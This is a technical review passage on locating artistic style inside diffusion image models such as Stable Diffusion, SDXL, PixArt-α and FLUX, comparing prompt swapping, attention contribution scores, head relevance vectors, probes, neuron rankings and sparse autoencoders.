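In causal tracing experiments, style appeared to be spread throughout the U-Net, with cross-attention playing little part. With LocoGen, changing two or three cross-attention layers was often enough to remove a style. These results can both be right because the experiments start from opposite conditions.

Restoring starts with a damaged prompt everywhere and repairs one layer. It tests whether that layer can bring the style back without help from the others. Replacing starts with the style prompt everywhere and takes it away from a few layers, which tests whether the rest can manage without them. Suppose that only two layers, A and B, supply a style:

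| Invented case | Restore A alone | Replace A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | The style returns | The style stays |
| The model needs both layers | The style doesn't return | The style disappears |

In the first case, only restoring identifies layer A, and in the second, only replacing does. A real network can contain both cases, with some pairs of layers backing each other up and others depending on each other.

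The experiments also differ in what they swap. Causal tracing copies activations at every denoising step, and by the middle of the clean run the latent already contains a partly formed image in Van Gogh's style. The activations of a self-attention or convolutional layer that processes this latent include features of that image. Copying them into the corrupted run can therefore bring in Van Gogh's brushwork even if the layer stores no knowledge of Van Gogh. LocoGen copies no image activations, so it can't transfer the image in this way.

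Another experiment by Basu, Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. They added noise to the entire text embedding, and restoring certain layers still brought the image close to the original. They concluded that the model can bypass the text completely if those layers have the right activations. The first self-attention layer may therefore matter for style because it passes on the look of the picture so far. One could test this by restoring that layer only during the first few steps, when the clean latent is still nearly all noise. If the style still returns, the leak from the finished picture can't be the main reason.

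Adding noise to an embedding can produce a vector unlike any the model was trained on, and the resulting image may go wrong in ways unrelated to style. Replacing the prompt with "a painting" keeps the input ordinary, so any change in the image is more likely to reflect the difference between Van Gogh and a generic painting. However, the result then depends on the choice of neutral prompt.

### What a search over neighboring layers can miss

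LocoGen examines only adjacent layers, which keeps the number of tests small. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a window of three has 68 possible positions. Allowing any three layers would give 54,740 combinations, far too many to try with several subjects and seeds each.

The layers that matter for a style may not be adjacent. If layers 20 and 60 can each turn the cat into glass, removing the prompt from a window around one of them barely changes the score, because the other still produces the style. The search then selects some third window whose effect happened to be slightly larger. A wider window doesn't help much, because it would have to cover 41 layers to include both, and would remove the prompt from most of the network.

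A greedy search is a practical compromise. The researcher keeps the neutral prompt in the best window, searches the remaining layers again, and repeats this until the score is close to that of the neutral images. This finds some distant backups, but it can miss a pair of layers if neither has any effect alone. The reverse experiment gives the stained-glass prompt to one window and "a cat" to all the other layers, which tests whether that window is sufficient.

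### Coarse and fine layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4

A year before LocoGen, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, gave different prompts to different cross-attention layers. They sorted the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by grid size, with coarse layers working on grids of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 positions and fine layers on 32 by 32 or 64 by 64. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers "red cube", the model drew a red lizard, and swapping the prompts produced a green cube.

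For a more systematic test, they used 64 pairs of prompts such as "red house, vector art" and "green bicycle, oil painting". They fed one prompt to some of the layers and the other prompt to the rest, expanding the first group in stages from none to all 16 layers, starting with the coarsest. They generated eight images for each pair at each stage, then measured the images' CLIP similarity to each object, color and style.

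The object changed as soon as the coarse layers received the new prompt, but the color changed fully only when the fine layers received it too. Style fell in between, and Voynov and colleagues concluded that every layer contributes to it because a style involves both shape and texture. In a stained-glass cat, for example, the lead lines divide the cat into shapes and the panes give it its colors.

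They also measured attention, using 2,000 prompts that combined 50 objects with 20 descriptions of style or texture. Coarse layers gave proportionally more attention to the object words, and fine layers to the appearance words. This agrees with the results of the prompt swaps, though attention weights alone would be weak evidence.

This differs from LocoGen's finding of two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same arrangement of cross-attention layers, partly because the two studies measured different contrasts. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "painting" leaves a painting, whereas changing "vector art" to "oil painting" affects outlines, shading and texture together. The two results could also both be right if all layers contribute to a style but two contribute much more than the rest.

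The exact layer is unclear because LocoGen's published list for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't show which numbering the reported result uses. The list has 32 entries because it counts key and value matrices separately, so entries 8 and 9 are the two matrices of one layer in the third down-block. If whole layers are numbered from zero instead, layer 8 is in the up path. Both candidates work on a 16-by-16 grid, so either one is among the layers that Voynov and colleagues called coarse. Searching only the fine layers for a style, on the assumption that style is surface texture, would be a mistake.

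### Three methods point to the same part of SDXL

The numbering is clearer for SDXL and allows a comparison with two style-transfer methods. The U-Net has 70 cross-attention layers in 11 groups, six of which have ten layers each. LocoGen's appendix numbers the layers in order from 0 to 69. The middle group in the first up-block, named `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` in the model's code, runs from layer 44 to layer 53, so a three-layer window starting at layer 45 lies entirely inside it.

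InstantStyle, a 2024 method that injects features from a reference image, attributes style to this same group and layout to the second group of the third down-block, which contains LocoGen's object layer (layer 15).

B-LoRA, also from 2024, found its locations by training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small addition to some of a model's weights while keeping the originals fixed. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) explains that B-LoRA learns one LoRA for content and one for style from a single image, each in its own block of SDXL. These are blocks 4 and 5 in B-LoRA's numbering. If that numbering covers the six ten-layer groups in order, block 5 is again the middle group of the first up-block. This match is less certain than InstantStyle's because it depends on that assumption.

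| Cross-attention layers in SDXL | Position | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 23 | Third down-block, second group | Objects (LocoGen), layout (InstantStyle) |
| 34 to 43 | First up-block, first group | Content (B-LoRA, if its count covers the ten-layer groups) |
| 44 to 53 | First up-block, second group | Style and some facts (LocoGen), style (InstantStyle), style (B-LoRA, on the same condition) |

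A randomly chosen layer would fall between 44 and 53 one time in seven, so a single match could easily be luck. Agreement between methods as different as changing the text, adding image features and training new weights is much more convincing. For an experiment on stained glass in SDXL, layers 44 to 53 are the obvious place to start. All three groups in the table work at the same resolution, the lowest in SDXL's U-Net, so the division into coarse and fine layers can't explain their different roles, and a layer's position in the sequence must matter as well.

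The results agree less on which layers control content. B-LoRA places content in the first up-block, while LocoGen and InstantStyle place objects and layout in a down-block. They may differ because "content" covers two things, with earlier layers controlling which objects appear where and later layers controlling the details of the subject.

Later work also found that two blocks don't separate style and content cleanly. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls B-LoRA's division coarse-grained and reports that B-LoRA couldn't recover a subject's ordinary appearance from a stylized picture. Given a picture of a stained-glass cat, for example, B-LoRA's content part would tend to keep some of the stained-glass look. *UnZipLoRA* therefore uses more blocks and separates style from content more finely within the up-blocks, which improved small details, especially in the style part. *ConsisLoRA* instead changes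 the training so that it learns the content first, holds it fixed, and then learns the style separately. This would be unnecessary if choosing the right blocks were enough to separate the two.

LoRA results also need some caution because training can put a style into a block that the original model hardly used for it. A successful style LoRA therefore shows that the block can carry the style once trained. Swapping prompts tests what the block does in the original model.

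### Which results extend to newer models

The evidence for newer models is mixed. Causal tracing's clearest finding, the single state in the text encoder, had already failed to hold for SDXL. The U-Net locations also have no direct equivalent in a diffusion transformer, which has no down and up paths. Swapping prompts in a few places has transferred better. Zarei and colleagues applied it to blocks of PixArt-α and FLUX.1, though they had to locate styles again.

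*CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) extends the work on training style and content separately. It still uses SDXL's text encoder and trains its content and style adapters on layer subsets that don't overlap. At generation time, two numbers control the strength of the adapters, so a user could keep the cat and weaken the glass style.

*SplitFlux* (2025) separates content from style in FLUX by retraining parts of the model on a single image. Its experiments used 40 images from earlier studies, including B-LoRA's. It reports combining content and style better than B-LoRA, *UnZipLoRA* and a simpler LoRA trained only on FLUX's single-stream blocks, as measured by similarity scores from two image encoders and the preferences of a vision-language model used in place of human judges. This shows that FLUX can learn to keep a style apart from its subject. Finding which layers produce a stained-glass style in an unmodified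 FLUX.1 still requires changing the prompt or the activations inside the original model.

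## Scoring transformer blocks and attention heads for a style

Searching by prompt swapping takes a lot of compute in a large diffusion transformer. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, and every window of blocks needs its own set of images. To use less compute, a researcher can generate the stained-glass images once, record how much the words "stained glass" add to the image tokens in each block, and rank the blocks by that amount. The researcher then needs to swap the prompt only in the top-ranked blocks.

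### How much a style word adds to the image

The attention weight on a style word is an obvious score, but it ignores the word's value vector. Zarei and colleagues use the attention contribution, which combines the two. For text token $j$ and image token $i$ in one block, it is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{O}\Big\|_2$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, $a^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $v^{h}_{j}$ is the token's value vector in that head. The matrix $W^{h}_{O}$ projects the head's output into the space of the image token's vector, and the double bars denote length. The researchers average this number over all image tokens, combine the results for the words that name the style, and average again over prompts and seeds to get one score for each block.

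In an invented example with a single head, two blocks handle the word "glass" differently:

| | Attention weight on "glass" | Length of the projected value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Block B | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

Block A's attention to "glass" is four times block B's, but block B adds three times as much to the image. Heads can also cancel one another. If one head adds 0.6 along some direction and another adds −0.6, their combined contribution along that direction is zero, although both heads attend to the word.

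A word's attention map can highlight a region where the word has no visible effect. In an early example from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the map for "yellow" faintly highlighted some floor tiles, but no yellow appeared there. The image was made with *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), a method for keeping colors on the right objects.

Raw attention weights are easier to justify for comparing positions in an image than for comparing blocks. *RegionRoute* (2026), a method for applying a style to one region, averages the weights on the style word over the heads and layers of FLUX.1 Kontext to map where the word acts. Within one head, a word has the same value vector for every image position, so the weights rank the positions correctly. Value vectors differ between blocks, so comparing blocks by their weights can be badly misleading.

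The attention contribution also has limitations. It measures length but not direction, so it doesn't show whether "glass" pushed the image toward lead lines or toward a church window. In FLUX.1, each block also multiplies the attention output by a gate before adding it to the image stream, and the formula omits that gate. A block in which every word has a large contribution will also rank high for any style. Dividing the score for "stained glass" by the score for "cat" in the same block would show whether the large contribution is specific to the style words.

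### Testing the ranking in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA

Zarei and colleagues checked the ranking by replacing the prompt with a neutral one in the $K$ highest-ranked blocks and measuring how much of the target, such as an artist's style, remained.

Besides the WikiArt artists, the prompt set includes celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters, and unsafe content such as nudity and violence. These other categories show whether the ranking identifies blocks specific to style or just the blocks where text matters most.

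How often each block ranked in the top 40% differed across the three models. A narrow set of blocks dominated in SANA, while the counts were more spread out in PixArt-α, though some blocks still appeared consistently. These counts measure how much different targets share the same blocks, not how many blocks any one style needs, since two styles could each depend on a few blocks without having any in common.

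In FLUX, withholding the target from the top $K$ blocks, with $K$ raised step by step, reduced recognition of copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more than recognition of animals. Withholding it from only two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Knowledge about animals seems to be spread over more of the model.

For styles, the most detailed results come from PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks. Giving the neutral prompt to four of them was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. Patrick Caulfield's style, which uses flat areas of color with heavy outlines, took few.

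These block counts depend on the cutoff for counting a style as removed, and a stricter cutoff would raise the count for every artist. The researchers used CSD, the style embedding described earlier, to compare the altered images with images generated without the style, and counted the style as removed once the result passed 0.82. They call this number a distance, but it makes more sense as a similarity, because an image that loses the style should move closer to the style-free images.

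Zarei and colleagues also suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. They grouped artists by the number of blocks their styles needed and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched known features of the artists' work. GPT-4o reported this pattern, and the researchers added example images that fit it. This is weak evidence, because a language model can easily find some theme in a list of famous names. Ratings of texture and detail from people who didn't know the block counts would be a better test. Stained glass has flat panes like Caulfield's areas of color, but also a dense network of lines, so it's unclear how many blocks the pattern would predict for it.

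The ranking is fast but not optimal. It did slightly worse than the search through every group of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, which included groups that wrap around from the last block to the first:

| Blocks that received the neutral prompt | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| Best window of six adjacent blocks | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Six blocks with the highest contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

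The ranking achieved about 85% of the search's effect with a 28th of the computation. The search considered only neighboring blocks, while the ranking could select any six in the model, so the contribution scores missed a better set that was available to them. For stained glass, a sensible compromise is to take the ten or so highest-ranked blocks and use prompt swapping to choose among them.

The ranking also doesn't determine $K$, the number of blocks. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right number still requires swapping prompts and scoring the images. They also point out that no benchmark exists with known style locations.

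### Retraining only the top blocks

Zarei and colleagues then used the ranking to decide which parts of PixArt-α to retrain. To remove styles, they chose the 30 artists the model imitated best and trained it to treat each artist's name as if the prompt said "a painting". Retraining only the top five blocks removed the styles about as well as retraining the whole model. It was also 15–20% faster, used about 30% less memory, and did less damage to other styles and to general image quality.

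They also taught the model new subjects, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. They retrained only nine blocks, chosen by ranking the blocks for the subject's general class, such as "dog". The resulting model followed prompts such as "a dog in origami style" more faithfully than a fully retrained model did.

Retraining five blocks is enough to erase a style, although removing Van Gogh's style by withholding his name takes about 12 blocks. A retrained block can learn to counteract the style coming from other blocks, whereas a block given a neutral prompt only stops supplying it. Erasing a style by retraining five blocks therefore doesn't show that those blocks contained the whole style.

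It also does not show that the choice of blocks mattered, because retraining any five blocks changes less of the model than retraining all 28. A control that retrains five random blocks is missing. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for social bias rather than style. They trained small additions to cross-attention layers so that the model would draw different groups of people in more equal proportions. The score was the distance from the target proportions, where 0 is a perfect match. For gender, it fell from 0.564 to 0.515 with layers they had selected by prompt swapping and to 0.542 with random layers. The selected layers also had modest advantages for age and race. Most retraining results need this control before they can count as evidence of where a style is stored.

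### Head relevance vectors

A score for a whole block can't separate the heads that respond to style from those that respond to objects. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately. They started with 34 visual concepts, such as Animals, Material and Image Style, each represented by ten words. The words for Image Style include "cartoon", "sepia" and "pop art". The scoring works as follows:

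1. Generate 2,100 images from varied prompts, using 50 denoising steps for each.
2. At every step and every head, pick one word at random for each concept and calculate how strongly the image positions would attend to each of the 34 words.
3. Average over the image positions and give one point to the concept with the highest result.
4. Add up the points. Each head awards 2,100 × 50 = 105,000 of them.

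If $c_n(h)$ is the number of points that head $h$ gives to concept $n$, the concept's head relevance vector has the entries

$$r_n(h) = 128\,\frac{c_n(h)}{\sum_{h'} c_n(h')}$$

The entries average 1, so an entry of 3 for Image Style means the head selected this concept three times as often as the average head.

Counting only the winner at each step keeps a few heads from dominating. The raw scores before the softmax are on average 8.1 times as large in one head as in another, and softmax turns large scores into much more extreme weights. However, the method doesn't use the value vectors, so a head could match style words perfectly and add almost nothing to the image. The method's scores therefore need a causal test.

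Park and colleagues test their ranking of heads with a method they call ordered weakening. They multiply a head's attention to the prompt's words by −2 at every generation step, starting with the most relevant head and adding the others one at a time, then repeat the process from the least relevant head. If the ranking is right, the concept should disappear after far fewer heads in the first sequence. In one example image for Material, the copper was gone after the 11 most relevant heads were weakened, but in the opposite order it remained visible until 71 heads had been weakened.

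For style, the researchers used prompts such as "a watercolor style painting of a castle", with ten styles, five landscapes and three seeds. Half of the styles, including watercolor, cubist and impressionist, were not among the words used to define the concept. The researchers plotted the CLIP score for the style words against the number of weakened heads, then measured the area between the curves for the two orders in which heads were weakened. This area was 9.46 for the head relevance vector, compared with −1.81, −1.89 and 2.20 for three random orders.

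This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter for style in general, including styles it wasn't built from. But there were only three random orders, and for Furniture one of them reached 8.38. The factor of −2 also makes a head push the image away from the words instead of just switching the head off. Since the weakening applies to every word in the prompt, it could remove the castle along with the watercolor. Scoring the castle as well would show whether the top heads are specific to style.

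The same vectors can strengthen a style. Park and colleagues used them in Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that reuses attention maps from the original image, by multiplying each head's attention to the new style word by that head's entry in the vector. The CLIP score for style edits rose from 0.3120 to 0.3424, compared with 0.3286 for the best competing method. In a survey with 28 valid responses, people chose these edits 2.39 times as often as those of the closest competitor.

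None of the concept list's words for Image Style resembles stained glass, although "glass" is listed under Material and "church" under Buildings. A researcher could add a new concept with words such as "leaded glass". When Park and colleagues added Tableware to the list, the vectors for the original 34 concepts hardly changed. The choice of words matters, however. The method found no useful order of heads for Facial Expressions, perhaps because its words were too broad.

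Head relevance vectors could also help with the double meaning of "stained glass". Park and colleagues corrected misread words by rescaling attention with twice the vector of the intended concept minus the vector of the unintended one. For "lavender" as a color, the intended concept was Color and the unintended one was Plants. Across ten such prompts, the share of misread images fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. For a cat in the style of stained glass, the natural choice would be Image Style as the intended concept and Buildings as the unintended one, although nobody seems to have tried it. The rescaling can be too strong in SDXL, because its 1,300 heads make some vector entries much larger. In that model, the correction for "a rose-colored vase" tended to turn most of the picture rose.

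Individual heads may control aspects of a style rather than the whole style. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) disables the attention map of chosen heads and guides generation away from the damaged result, which amplifies what those heads contribute. Targeting some heads amplified texture, while targeting others amplified color tone, geometry or lighting, and combining heads combined their effects. Stained glass might therefore depend on one group of heads for the lead lines and another for the glowing color.

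### Where in the picture the style words act

Attention can also show which parts of a picture a style word affects. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced heatmaps made by enlarging a word's cross-attention maps to the size of the image and adding them up over heads, layers and steps. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) used these heatmaps to test whether SDXL separates content words from style words, on 16,000 prompts that combined 80 objects, 50 artists and movements, and four sentence patterns.

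For each image, they kept only the strongest regions of the two heatmaps and calculated their intersection over union (IoU), the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Some overlap occurs between any two words, so they compared the result with a baseline:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mIoU}_B - \mathrm{IoU}_{CS}$$

$\mathrm{IoU}_{CS}$ is the overlap between the content word and the style word. $\mathrm{mIoU}_B$ is the average overlap between either of them and the remaining words of the prompt. A positive $\Delta$ means that the content and style words overlap less with each other than they do, on average, with the rest of the prompt.

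On average, the content and style maps were separate at every threshold the researchers tried. For "a painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style", the content map covered the giraffe and the style map covered most of the rest. But the separation varied widely by subject and artist. The average $\Delta$ was 0.43 for giraffes and 0.03 for people. Among artists, it was 0.35 for Dürer, 0.12 for Van Gogh and −0.07 for Rembrandt, the only artist with a negative average. In two images, the artist's name added content as well as style. A cow in Rembrandt's style wore clothes, which the style map partly covered, and a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, had a woman beside it.

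A high $\Delta$ does not prove that the model has separated style from content. The giraffe in a Cubist painting should be Cubist too, even if the word "Cubism" gets more attention in the background. The style can reach the giraffe through self-attention, or through fairly weak attention to the style word. For a cat made of stained glass, the style words have to affect the cat's body, so the maps might well overlap in a good image. Little overlap could mean that the model has put a stained-glass window behind an ordinary cat.

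Tang and colleagues found that attention for descriptive adjectives in Stable Diffusion spreads too broadly, so they affect more of the image than the object they describe. This may be an advantage for a style, which normally covers the whole picture. Heatmaps are therefore most useful for checking specific suspicions, such as whether "glass" acts mainly on a window frame. They can't be used to rank layers because they add all the layers together.

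### Styles that the prompt leaves open

All of these scores need a style word. The prompt "a painting of a cat" doesn't specify oil or watercolor, but the model still has to render the cat in some style. Zaleska and colleagues studied such choices with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the final image from a layer's activations.

One study generated many images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label each one, for example as a man or a woman. For every layer and denoising step, it averaged the activations over the image positions and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the label from these averages. The layers with the most accurate probes became candidates for intervention.

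In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on activations taken just after self-attention were generally more accurate than probes taken after cross-attention, with the best results near the middle of the U-Net. When the researchers steered images with directions taken from the probes, the distance from equal proportions of men and women was 0.085 for self-attention layers and 0.365 for cross-attention layers in the same blocks. They propose that the choice of gender starts in the random noise and that self-attention spreads it until it is consistent throughout the image.

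Choosing layers by probe accuracy also worked in SDXL. Steering the best 20 of the 70 self-attention layers made "a photo of the USA president" show Barack Obama in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 raised success to 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more.

The experiments covered gender, age, race, presidents and the pose of a dog, but not style. For a style that the prompt leaves open, the results suggest looking at self-attention as well as cross-attention. This is consistent with the earlier finding that restoring a self-attention layer could bring back Van Gogh's style. One could test this directly by generating many images from "a painting of a cat", labeling them as oil, watercolor and so on, and training probes on those labels.

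Stained glass would be harder, because a probe needs examples with and without the style, and that prompt will rarely produce it. Zaleska and colleagues had the same difficulty getting images of old people, so they added hints such as gray hair to the prompts. Adding "stained glass" to some prompts would supply the missing examples, but a probe could then succeed by detecting those words in the activations instead of the style of the image.

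This problem also affects one of the study's conclusions. Its probes often distinguished images generated with the prompt "a photo of a person" from those generated with more specific prompts, at test accuracies between 57% and 89%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses a different mechanism for choices the prompt leaves unstated. But the prompts differ, so the activations should differ somewhat even if the mechanism is the same.

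### When attention scores mislead

The style can also reach the image through tokens other than the style words, such as CLIP's end token. Park and colleagues left the special tokens at the start and end of the prompt unchanged in their weakening test, so the style could still reach the image through those tokens even if the style words were weakened in all 128 heads. Zarei and colleagues' ranking also counts only the style words, but their check is more thorough because it replaces the text of the whole prompt.

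Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found an extreme case in Qwen-Image. This model encodes prompts with a vision-language model, which wraps every prompt in a fixed chat template. The image network receives the prompt's tokens and the five template tokens that come after them. For the prompt "An apple", 23% of the image tokens' attention went to those five tokens and only 2% to the prompt's own two. On a benchmark of short prompts, the five tokens received 76% of the attention that went from image tokens to text.

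Template tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the network. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, most images barely changed. In the first block, the image tokens take in information from the prompt. In the second, the template tokens take in the object's identity from the image tokens, and later blocks get it from the template tokens. The heads that attended most to the prompt's words were mostly unnecessary. Removing a quarter of all heads in the late denoising steps, chosen by how much they attended to those words, lowered benchmark accuracy by only 1.4 points.

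Li and colleagues tracked objects, and style information might move through the model differently. But if Qwen-Image processes stained glass the way it processes an apple, scoring heads on the words "stained" and "glass" would favor heads that contribute little and miss those that maintain the style. FLUX.1 has no chat template, but its text tokens also attend to the image and could pick up the style from it.

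Scoring all the text tokens together can catch such routes. At a given block, the researcher keeps the image activations fixed, replaces the text activations from the stained-glass run with those from the neutral run, and measures how much the total attention output changes. This score includes anything that "cat", an end token or a template token carries, but it misses style already in the image stream.

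FLUX.1's pooled text embedding bypasses attention, so attention scores can't measure its effect. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) measured its importance by setting it to zero. In FLUX schnell, the average CLIP score fell from 30.1 to 29.0 for 10-token prompts, but only from 33.1 to 32.8 for 77-token prompts. In another model, HiDream-Fast, removing the embedding made no difference at either length. *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for training text-to-image models, likewise found that pooled embeddings helped only marginally and left them out.

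These tests measured overall quality and agreement with the prompt, so they don't rule out a larger effect on style. Starodubcev and colleagues made a car look old or modern by shifting only the pooled embedding, so it can change a whole object's appearance. "A cat, stained glass" is also a very short prompt, the kind for which the pooled embedding mattered most in FLUX schnell. A useful check before ranking blocks in FLUX.1 is therefore to replace only the pooled embedding with the one for "a cat" and measure how much of the stained-glass style disappears.

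## Finding neurons and sparse features that respond to a style

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the layers where Basu and colleagues found artists' styles turn a text token into keys and values of 1,280 numbers each. The same numbers also help the model draw cats, houses and weather. To find something more specific to a style such as stained glass, a researcher can rank the individual numbers, or neurons, by their response to that style, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for directions that span many neurons.

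### Ranking neurons by z-score

Basu and colleagues ranked neurons for artists' styles. For stained glass, their method would go as follows:

1. Write $N_1$ prompts that name the style and $N_2$ prompts that don't.
2. In each prompt, take the embedding of the last token of the subject phrase ("glass" in "stained glass") and multiply it by the located layer's key or value matrix.
3. For each of the 1,280 neurons, calculate how clearly its values differ between the two groups.
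4. Rank the neurons by the size of this difference, ignoring its sign, and switch off the top ones while the model generates an image.

The measure of difference is a z-score. Its standard form for two groups is

$$z_n = \frac{\mu_n - \mu'_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2/N_1 + \sigma_n'^2/N_2}}$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $n$ over the prompts with the style, and $\mu'_n$ and $\sigma'_n$ are the same quantities for the prompts without it.

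Switching off 30, 50 or 100 neurons lowered the CLIP score for the artist's style, and switching off more neurons removed more of the style. Image quality also got worse. Switching off 100 random neurons in the same layers would show how much of the lost style comes from general damage.

The keys and values depend only on the text, so this ranking needs no images and is the same at every denoising step. It therefore finds neurons that respond to the words "stained glass", so the control prompts that mention a stained-glass window belong in the group without the style.

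A high z-score also doesn't mean a large effect. In an invented example with 50 prompts per group, neuron A rises by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in both groups. Neuron B rises by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their z-scores are 5 and 25, so B ranks higher although it changes a twentieth as much. Requiring a minimum change in the mean would exclude neurons like B.

### Why one neuron serves several attributes

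Basu and colleagues suggest that image quality fell because the neurons they switched off also carry information about other attributes. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes a common explanation for this overlap, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a direction across many neurons, with only a few concepts active at once.

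Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and the model uses the directions (1, 0) for stained glass, (−0.5, 0.87) for cats and (−0.5, −0.87) for the color blue. If an image contains only one of the three, the activation points along that concept's direction and away from the other two, so later layers can tell which one it is. But the first neuron helps represent all three, so switching it off erases stained glass and also weakens cats and blue. If a cat and stained glass occur together, their directions partly cancel and both signals drop by half. With 1,280 neurons, the model can use many thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so this interference is much smaller, but every neuron still helps represent many concepts.

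### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover these directions from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ of length $d$ into a much longer list $s$ of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{act}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho\, f_\rho$$

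The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the two vectors $b$ are learned. Each feature $\rho$ has a value $s_\rho$, which measures how active it is, and a decoder direction $f_\rho$, which it adds to the reconstruction. If feature 1,200 corresponded to stained glass, $s_{1200}$ would be high at positions where the cat is made of panes, and $f_{1200}$ would be the direction to add to other images.

Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. Since the SAE has more features than the activation has numbers, it could simply copy the activation if it were free to use them all, and its features would explain nothing. The function $\sigma$ and the loss therefore have to keep most features at zero. Researchers mainly use three rules:

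| Rule | How it keeps features at zero | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Replaces negative values with zero and adds $\lambda \sum_\rho \lvert s_\rho \rvert$ to the loss | The penalty also shrinks the values of useful features. |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ highest values at each position | A patch of plain sky gets as many features as a detailed face. |
| JumpReLU | Keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature | The jump at the threshold gives no useful gradient, so training needs an approximation. |

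The SAE can lower its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, *DifFRACT* rescales each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step.

TopK directly sets the number of active features, but it can also produce meaningless ones. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge of the image, regardless of what the image showed. They suspect the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it can't find $k$ meaningful features.

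Another common problem is dead features, which never activate and waste part of the dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues added a second loss term that trains the features that have been inactive longest to predict the error left by the active ones.

SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. In the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through denoising, ten features per position explained 50.9% of the variance and twenty explained 57.0%. The unexplained variance could easily include part of a style. Replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction would change the image even without any edit, so researchers usually intervene on a feature by adding its direction to the original activation.

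### Gathering activations over positions and steps

Each position in an image supplies one training example. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million captions. Each run produced a 16-by-16 grid of activation vectors in every block they studied, giving 384 million vectors per block. Each block has one SAE for all positions, so the same stained-glass feature can be active on the cat's ear in one image and on a teapot in another.

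They trained on each block's update, which is its output minus its input, so the features describe what that block adds. Shabalin and colleagues instead used the residual stream of FLUX.1, which also contains everything earlier blocks added. A stained-glass feature in the residual stream after block 18 shows that the style is present there, but an earlier block may have added it.

In a model with many denoising steps, activations change greatly as the noise disappears, which complicates training an SAE. Surkov and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single step. Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations from 200,000 prompts at the start, middle and end of 50 steps, and trained separate SAEs for each point. Each SAE therefore suits its noise level, but features don't correspond across SAEs, so a researcher has to match the "cartoon" feature at one step with its nearest equivalent at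 another.

A third option is to give one SAE the time $t$ as an extra input, as *TIDE* does for diffusion transformers. Its abstract reports features at several levels, including 3D structure and object class, and presents style transfer as one application. *DifFRACT* measured the effect of this input in a related kind of network. For the text stream of FLUX.1 schnell, leaving out the time either doubled the reconstruction error or required several times as many active features.

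Treating each step separately may matter less in a U-Net. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on one step of SDXL Turbo, and these SAEs still explained much of the variance over four steps and over the 20 steps of the ordinary SDXL model.

### Choosing a feature for stained glass

A trained SAE comes with thousands of unlabeled features. To find those for a style, a researcher can compare how much each one contributes to the total activation with and without the style. Adapted from the score that Surkov and colleagues use, the difference is

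$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{\bar{s}_\rho^{\,\text{glass}}}{\sum_{\rho'} \bar{s}_{\rho'}^{\,\text{glass}}} - \frac{\bar{s}_\rho^{\,\text{neutral}}}{\sum_{\rho'} \bar{s}_{\rho'}^{\,\text{neutral}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_\rho$ is the average value of feature $\rho$ over the image positions. The original version compares one pair of images and uses only the positions inside a mask of the relevant object. For stained glass, one would also average over several subjects and seeds. *SAeUron*, a method for removing concepts, selects features in a similar way.

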